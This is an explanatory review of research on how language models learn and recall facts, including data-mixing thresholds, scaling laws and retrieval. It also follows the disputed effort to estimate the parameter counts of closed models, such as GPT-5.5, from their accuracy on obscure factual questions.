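Repeating some people more often than others shortened the plateau, because the model could learn the attention patterns from the frequent people and use them for the rest. However, the model learned about the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and adding everyone else later gave better results than using either an even or an uneven mix throughout.

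Zucchet and colleagues also found that when a model began to learn real details about the people in its training text, it also began to give confident false answers about people it had never seen. When they fine-tuned it on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so fine-tuning probably damaged the stored facts themselves. This may help explain why Gekhman and others found more errors on other facts when they fine-tuned a model on new ones.

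### When facts compete with other text

Real training text contains much more than short factual statements. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy began to rise steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

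Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned nearly all the biographies within their capacity after 1,000 appearances, but those models were trained only on biographies. So the number of appearances alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a fact.

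Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for limited capacity. Let r be the share of biographies in the text and p the chance that a prediction within that share requires a particular fact. Spending one more bit of capacity on facts lowers the average prediction error by r × p. Spending it on web text lowers the error by (1 − r) × g(M), where g(M) is the benefit that a model with capacity M gets on web text from one extra bit. A well-trained model should spend the bit where it helps more, so it will learn the facts only if

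r × p > (1 − r) × g(M).

Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so g(M) is smaller for them and the facts become worth storing. Since prediction error on web text falls as a power of model size, the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

1 / M^(a + 1),

where a describes how quickly the error falls. The researchers measured a as 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. In an experiment with biographies of different frequencies, the exponent was 1.15. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare.

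That is far less than the 1,650-fold difference that Smith and colleagues' formula implies. But their S counts works on a topic, and most additional works probably add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The two results would agree if mentions of a typical paper increased only 2.3-fold when the literature on its topic grew tenfold, which is plausible but untested.

Because of this competition, removing facts can increase the number a model learns. When biographies made up a moderate share of the training data, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. Keeping a random 56% of them, so that each appeared more often, raised accuracy to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the key details increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

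These experiments do not distinguish competition for capacity from forgetting between appearances. Removing half of the biographies makes the rest appear at shorter intervals, so Chang and colleagues' explanation would also predict an improvement.

The sudden jumps also depend on many facts being of the same kind and frequency. Real facts differ in both, so they cross their thresholds at different points and average accuracy rises smoothly, as in Smith and colleagues' results. Gu and colleagues still found signs of a threshold in real models. On PopQA, the popularity above which models reached 60% accuracy was generally lower for larger models within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. This comparison is correlational and measures popularity by page views, which have the weaknesses described above.

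### More tokens for a small model

Reasoning can have a learning threshold, as factual recall does. When Gu and colleagues mixed slope calculations into web text, small models went from failure to success just as abruptly as they did with biographies. This happened even though every worked slope calculation teaches the same procedure, which applies to any pair of points, whereas an example about one person's birthplace doesn't help with another's. Because of that difference, training a small model on more text might be expected to improve its reasoning more than its store of facts.

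The evidence for a general difference between facts and reasoning is weak. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. For each of nine tests, they fitted the formula

loss = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + L₀,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, both in billions. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and L₀ is the part that neither size nor data can remove. Doubling the tokens multiplies the second term by 2^(−β), and doubling the parameters multiplies the first by 2^(−α). The published exponents imply these reductions:

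| Test | Content | First term, parameters doubled | Second term, tokens doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Specific facts | 15% | 49% |
| Natural Questions | Facts people search for | 22% | 22% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations of a scene | 24% | 28% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 18% | 18% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10% | 6% |

The two columns concern different parts of the loss, so a row doesn't show whether parameters or tokens help more. There is no clear division between facts and reasoning in the last column. SimpleQA seems to benefit most from extra text, but its figure is unstable and falls to 31% in a second fit that includes results with retrieval. Accuracy on SimpleQA and Natural Questions also hardly changed across these small models. Extra training made the correct answers more probable, but usually not probable enough for the models to give them.

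The study mainly compared training on text with retrieval, searching a collection of text and putting relevant passages in the prompt. Once a model had trained on about five tokens per parameter (about 5 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters), adding a token to the searchable collection typically lowered the loss more than training on another token. Setting up the search also takes computation, and for the smallest models it took more than training did.

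Retrieval helped even when the passages came from text the model had already trained on. For models with 728 million parameters or more, these passages gave 72–92% of the improvement that new text gave. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from giving the model access again to text it has already seen. The result doesn't show whether the models had stored the facts in these passages but failed to recall them, because a passage would help just as much if the model had never retained its contents.

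## Inferring a model's size from what it knows

If larger models know more rare facts, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from its score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of parameters in their leading models, so outsiders usually infer it from a model's serving speed and price. The estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Bojie Li used factual questions to estimate that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers reran the analysis with corrections and got about 1.5 trillion, and Li's July revision gives 4.7 trillion. All three estimates use largely the same questions.

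### From a score to a size

The test has 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li set the tiers with six reference models. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the previous tier's doesn't.

| Tier | Reference model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
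| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year Hunan Normal University was founded |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | None answers correctly | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Questions in tiers 5 to 7 come from Wikidata or ask about computer scientists. To get full credit on a question about a scientist, a model must name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author.

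Li calls such facts incompressible because a model can't work out when a town was founded and so has to store the year. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the facts it stores set a minimum size. For the test's 1,400 answers alone, that minimum is only about 6,300 parameters, assuming 9 bits per answer, which is about what Li estimates for a founding year. The estimates in the trillions depend instead on a correlation among models of known size.

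In the revised version, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N,

where A is the accuracy averaged over the seven tiers and N is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159).

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the exponent is 0.584 / 0.159 = 3.67, and N is about 4,700 billion.

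To check the method, Li left out each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size. This is a fair test for open-weight models, but it doesn't test whether the line also fits closed models, which may differ in their training and in how often they refuse to answer.

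### What a few points are worth

Inferring size from accuracy magnifies small differences in accuracy. A change of 5 percentage points multiplies or divides the size estimate by 10^(0.05 / 0.159), or about 2. A change of 10 points does so by about 4, and a change of 20 points by about 18. The elicitation method can easily change accuracy by this much.

Refusals have a particularly large effect on the size estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. From these scores, the formula gives estimates of about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the newer model over 20 times smaller. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model, so refusals probably explain most of the drop.

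Size estimates for the Claude Opus models depend heavily on how refusals are scored. The original version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and successive Opus models' scores without thinking rose from 52.4% to 65.7%. Li took the rise as a sign that Anthropic had been making the models larger. The revised version has no penalty, and later Opus models score lower as they refuse more questions. Taken literally, the new scores would mean that Anthropic had been making the models smaller.

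Without a penalty for wrong answers, models gain by guessing. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses to answer, is then 2.2 trillion parameters, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 is 538 billion. When Li restored the one-point penalty, both estimates were 1.2 trillion. Nobody outside the companies knows which comparison is closer to the truth.

Thinking adds an average of 2.3 points in the revised version, which would raise a size estimate by about 40%. But the effect on individual models ranges from −11.0 to +17.3 points. Switching thinking on could therefore cut a model's estimated size to a fifth or multiply it by twelve, even though its weights haven't changed.

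### How the first estimate reached 9.7 trillion

The original line, fitted to 89 open-weight models, had a slope of 14.7 points and an intercept of 0.132. For models that could run with or without thinking, Li reported the higher score. GPT-5.5's best score with the penalty was 71.9%, which gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran Li's code and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li had written that they were left negative. For example, with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, a model that answers every question in a tier and gets 5% right should score 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 for that tier.

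This floor mostly raises the scores of small models, which tend to guess when they don't know. Models below 1 billion parameters scored about 5% overall with the floor and about −39% without it, while models above 500 billion scored 57% with it and 51% without. The floor therefore narrows the gap between small and large models' scores and flattens the fitted line, so an extra point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size. Ten extra points multiplied the size estimate by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it.

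Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous. In 86 of them, the name in the question belonged to at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each. The other 45 used a name that at least three Wikidata entries share. For example, the answer key placed Cape Simpson in Greenland, but there are others in Alaska and Antarctica. Sturgeon and Chan separately excluded two hand-written questions because their answers were wrong or disputed. The search was mostly automatic, so it missed other faults, such as films with several screenwriters but only one in the answer key.

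Removing the floor and the flagged questions changed the estimates as follows, in trillions of parameters:

| Model | Actual size | Original estimate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

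The corrections brought the estimates for these three open-weight models closer to their actual sizes, but worsened the fit across all the open-weight models. Removing the floor lowered R², the share of the variation in accuracy that size explains, from 0.917 to 0.815, and widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 in each direction to 5.7. For GPT-5.5, the corrected interval is about 0.3 to 8.3 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan therefore treat their estimate of 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method is unreliable, and say they remain quite uncertain about the model's true size.

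The original estimate had another weakness at the top of the scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the study, scored 1.0% on tier 6, while GPT-5.5 with thinking scored 43.2%. That tier added about 6 points to GPT-5.5's average, which multiplied its estimated size by about 2.6. But no open-weight model had a comparable score on tier 6, so the study had no data on what size such a score implies.

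### Li's reply and the revised estimates

Li accepted much of the criticism. An AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before publication. Li also published estimates under other scoring choices, still using the original questions. These are the results in trillions of parameters:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, line fitted to mixture-of-experts models only |
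|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | Raised to zero | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | Kept | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 | Raised to zero | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 1 | Kept | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

(The original method gives 8.8 trillion here because these scores are for GPT-5.5 without thinking. The R² values are for lines fitted to all the open-weight models.)

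Li had chosen the scoring rule that best fitted the open-weight models, but how well a rule fits is a poor guide to whether its estimate is right. Three of the rules have an R² between 0.908 and 0.920, and their estimates for Opus 4.7 range from 1.7 to 3.6 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the paper should have given a range and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

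The revised version drops the penalty, which also makes the floor irrelevant. It removes 89 questions, leaving 1,311, and gives each estimate a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, that is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li argues that a rule with no adjustable settings is better because nobody can tune it to produce a preferred answer. This is sensible, but it doesn't make the rule neutral between models that guess and models that refuse.

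The interval also omits uncertainty about the scoring rule. With the revised questions and a one-point penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion parameters with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it. Few open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, and none in the study exceeds 1.6 trillion, so any estimate above that is an extrapolation. Individual errors can be large even within the range. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking is about a tenth of its actual size.

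The extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the fitted line. The instructions in Pine AI's public code repository, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), give a line with a slope of 14.9 points and an intercept of 0.218. For models between 1 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, this line is only 2 to 6 points below the one in the revised paper, but with it, GPT-5.5's revised score of 82.6% gives an estimate of about 12 trillion parameters instead of 4.7 trillion.

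The repository also lists later documents on how easily a company could manipulate the estimate of its own model's size, and on an estimator designed to resist this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page provides 170 models' answers to the individual questions, with refusals counted as wrong. Neither is an independent replication. That would require new questions and models whose sizes the testers learn only afterwards.

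### Total and active parameters

The relationship between size and accuracy is much more robust than the size estimates for closed models. Sturgeon and Chan found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 points to accuracy for small, large, dense and mixture-of-experts models alike.

Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. In the original version, total size explained 79% of the variation in these models' scores and active size 51%. The revised figures are 67% and 41%. Sturgeon and Chan point out that the gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. When they compared typical errors in estimating size, the error for active parameters was only about 13% larger than for total parameters.

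A comparison with dense models is more convincing. For a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, the revised line for such models predicts an accuracy of 68%. The line for dense models predicts 66% at 600 billion parameters and 48% at 37 billion. The mixture-of-experts model therefore resembles a dense model of the same total size in its factual knowledge. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on invented biographies, in which mixture-of-experts models stored facts in nearly all their parameters.

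### Facts per parameter over time

Small models have improved rapidly at many other tasks. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this improvement with what they call capability density:

density = effective size / actual size.

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match its score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 7 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2.

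Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula relating model size and the amount of training text to how well the models predicted correct answers. They used other open models to convert this measure into test scores. They then calculated the density of 29 base models from MMLU and four tests of logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier and has nearly three times as many parameters.

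Sturgeon and Chan doubt the result, partly because the reference models are so small. They also suggest that developers may have used more computation to train small models. A model trained on much more than 1 trillion tokens can have a high density for that reason alone. Models of a given size would still have become more capable, but not necessarily because anyone had found a better way to train them.

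Li added release date to the fitted line to test whether factual knowledge per parameter had grown in the same way. If knowledge per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by 1.29 points a month. In the revised version, the measured rise across 100 open-weight models was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. In the original version, the change across 96 models was −0.10 points a month.

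Li also compared the trend with scores that developers had published on other tests:

| Test | Open-weight models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |

We would expect this pattern if developers had found ways to get more reasoning, but not more facts, out of the same number of parameters. Ten models are too few to conclude much from SimpleQA alone, but its result agrees with that of the larger test.

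Li says this falsifies the densing law. Sturgeon and Chan object that the law was never about recalling rare facts. They draw the narrower conclusion that open-weight models of a given size did not get better at Li's questions between 2023 and April 2026. That finding held when they accounted for differences between developers, left out thinking models and reference models, and changed the floor.

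Li's interval still allows some improvement. Its upper end is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, about as much as making a model 1.8 times larger. That would be a substantial gain in facts per parameter, though far below the elevenfold yearly increase implied by a doubling every 3.5 months. Li also measured the average trend, whereas Xiao and colleagues followed the best models at each date, so a few unusually knowledgeable small models could have appeared without changing Li's result much.
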